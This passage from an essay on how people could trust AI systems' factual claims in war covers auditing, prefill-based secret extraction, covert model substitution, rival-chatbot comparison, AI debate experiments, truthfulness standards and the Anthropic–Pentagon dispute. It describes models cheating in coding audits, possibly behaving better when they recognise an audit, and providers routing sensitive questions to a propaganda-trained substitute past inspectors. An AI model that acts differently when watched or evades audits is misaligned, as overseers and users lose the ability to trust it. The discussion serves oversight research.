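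That is encouraging for Anthropic's managers, but outsiders would see a company checking its own product. Independent auditors usually have less access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) says they can generally only send text to an unreleased model and read its replies. The most effective way to extract a secret in that study was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. A maker can decide whether to let auditors use this technique.

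Auditors may also need the maker's help to stop a model recognising the audit. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored simulated coding sessions on how hard they were to tell from real ones. The average score was 4.6%, but it rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had instructions, tools and code from real use. The extra realism didn't significantly change how often models cheated, so there was no clear sign that they had been behaving better for the auditors, although a model trained to fool inspectors might do so.

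An audit convinces only people who trust the auditor, however good its methods are. Russia would not accept a British institute's clean report on an American model, nor would the United States accept a Russian institute's clean report on a Russian model. Each government could ask to send its own inspectors, but the other would probably regard them as spies.

### Is the audited model the one that answers?

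A service can pass an audit with one model and answer the public with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study of model substitution, lists some of the substitutes a provider could quietly use: a smaller model, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a version with extra training. The usual motive is to save money, but a government could use extra training to add propaganda to a model that inspectors had already approved.

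Researchers try to detect this by checking whether the service's answers have the same statistical pattern as answers from a copy they trust. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sets up such a test for relays, which resell access to models. The test uses 16 models from 10 families and covers complete substitution, altered settings, and mixed routing, where the relay sends only some requests to a substitute.

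Mixed routing would be the natural choice for a propagandist. If a service diverted a random 1% of requests, an auditor who asked 100 questions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one diverted answer, but could easily miss a single odd answer. If the service diverted only questions about one massacre, the auditor could ask a thousand questions about other subjects and detect nothing. The auditor therefore has to test the subjects on which the maker has a motive to lie, and disguise those tests as ordinary questions.

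A match shows that the service behaves like the reference copy on the questions asked, but not that the copy is honest. An opponent can also doubt a copy supplied by the maker, but with open weights the opponent can make its own. Hardware that signs a record of the software it is running could strengthen the evidence that the service runs the same model as the copy, if the opponent trusts the company that made the chip.

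### Past answers and rival systems

Anyone can compare a system's old answers with what later turned out to be true. For example, if a chatbot's answers about who held each village were recorded with their dates, both armies could check them once it became clear where the front had been. The record has to include every answer, because the maker could otherwise publish only the accurate ones.

If 200 randomly chosen answers contain no lies, the true rate of lying on similar questions is probably below 1.5% (with 95% confidence). That estimate may not hold for questions unlike those sampled, since a dishonest maker could keep its system truthful for years and then have it lie during an invasion. Answers that hurt the maker's own side are the most informative part of a record, because a liar trying to build a reputation would have to accept the harm each one did. The BBC's German service earned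 its reputation by reporting British defeats.

Readers can also put the same question to systems whose makers have opposing interests. If an American and a Chinese chatbot agree on a fact that embarrasses China, the Chinese company's influence can't easily explain the agreement. Readers can run this test without inside access to either system. But rival models learn from many of the same web pages and may find the same article when they search, so their agreement may rest on a single source. If the systems disagree, readers learn that the fact is disputed but need outside evidence to settle it.

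### Two systems arguing before a judge

Debate goes further by having the systems attack each other's answers. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them. The judge doesn't have to trust either system. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would give the honest side an advantage.

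*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an early test in which judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after hearing one human adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. With AI debaters, the two methods did not differ significantly.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which AI debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But when the judges heard from only a single adviser, they became less accurate as that adviser became more persuasive.

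Later experiments were closer to real disputes. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people online who held either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them judge factual claims about it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge answered before and after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

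| Subject | Human judges' accuracy with one adviser | Human judges' accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories (2024) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Covid-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known technology (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate beat a single adviser each time, but its verdicts became much less reliable. If judges are equally accurate whichever side is right, and their verdicts are correct 88% of the time, a verdict for one side is about 7 times as likely when that side is right as when it is wrong. At 57.6% accuracy, it is only 1.4 times as likely. In the story debates, the debaters could quote from the story, and software told the judge which quotations were genuine. That is an unusual advantage, since two sides in a war seldom agree on a text that settles the question.

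Most people consult one chatbot at a time, so the single-adviser results also matter. When a judge in the Covid-19 study began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Debate also helped the Covid-19 sceptics, but for them its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is risky. In one of Carro's tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

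*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement over a single independent critique. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that rhetorical tricks can exploit human judges' biases even when a question has a known answer.

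A judge can avoid some of this by ignoring eloquence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a procedure in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass five of them about once in a thousand times.

Prisoner lists allow a check of this kind. Suppose an army's model lists 300 prisoners but the army holds only 200 of them. If the enemy picks ten names at random and asks to speak to each man, the chance that the army can produce all ten is below 2%. The enemy can therefore test the list without trusting the model, but this test can't detect prisoners who were left off the list. If the army holds 300 men and lists only 200, it can still produce everyone the enemy asks for.

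### Who would decide what is true?

Customers could rely on a common standard instead of checking each system themselves. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published before chatbots were widely used, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as too likely to be false. Certification bodies would test whether systems met the standard, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged.

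The standard requires truthfulness rather than honesty, so nobody has to establish what a model believes. It also prevents a maker from complying by training its model to believe the propaganda, which a standard requiring only honesty would allow.

Mistral's unqualified "yes" about the capture of Volnoye would probably count as negligent, since Claude was able to trace every report to Russia's Defence Ministry. An answer that attributed the claim to the ministry would be acceptable. The proposal requires only that a system sound no surer than the evidence allows, even when it can't determine who holds a village on the night of a battle.

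The main danger, which Evans and colleagues discuss at length, is that a government could capture the body that decides what is false. War makes this more likely because it gives governments both a strong motive and emergency powers. A British adjudicator judging the corpse factory story in April 1917 would have had *The Times*, Reuters and a minister's answer in Parliament on one side and German denials on the other, and could easily have certified the lie. China already has a state-controlled standard, which requires chatbots to follow the government's line on political subjects.

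Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Systems should be free to express almost any view with a suitable warning, such as that it "would probably be considered false by the truth adjudication system". Rulings should depend on outside evidence, and new evidence should be able to overturn them. Several bodies could share the work, or one decentralised body could do it, modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. They concede that with more bodies, there are more chances for someone to capture one.

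These safeguards would help most in countries at peace. A government at war can censor the outside evidence and suspend the right to dissent from a ruling. A certificate from a body in one warring country should carry little weight with the other side, but readers could compare verdicts from bodies in hostile and neutral countries, much as they can compare rival chatbots.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

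A maker's own government may distrust it too. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

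Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options, including further review.

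A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker won't change it during a war, and a maker that objects to some uses has a motive to change it. The majority accepted that the Pentagon's fear of such a change was reasonable, which requires less evidence than finding that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

Anthropic's side can answer that any company able to update its models could interfere with them, so the ability alone doesn't set Anthropic apart. It differed in stating its objections openly. A company planning secret sabotage would have found it easier to sign the contract and keep quiet. If governments punish makers for stating their limits, other makers will learn to hide theirs, and it will be harder to know what any model has been built to refuse.

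The dispute could serve as a costly signal to other countries. Anthropic risked a large contract and much of its defence business, and a company that was only pretending to have limits would probably have given way. This is some evidence that Anthropic will resist its government over weapons and surveillance. It is much weaker evidence that Claude would tell an enemy the truth, because the dispute was not about that. A foreign government could also still suspect that Washington would one day compel the company to cooperate in secret.

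The Pentagon could protect itself from later changes to the model by running a fixed copy on its own computers, but it would still depend on whatever Anthropic had trained into that copy. If the Pentagon could also retrain the copy, Anthropic could no longer guarantee that the model kept to its rule against lying, and an enemy negotiator would have to trust the Pentagon instead.
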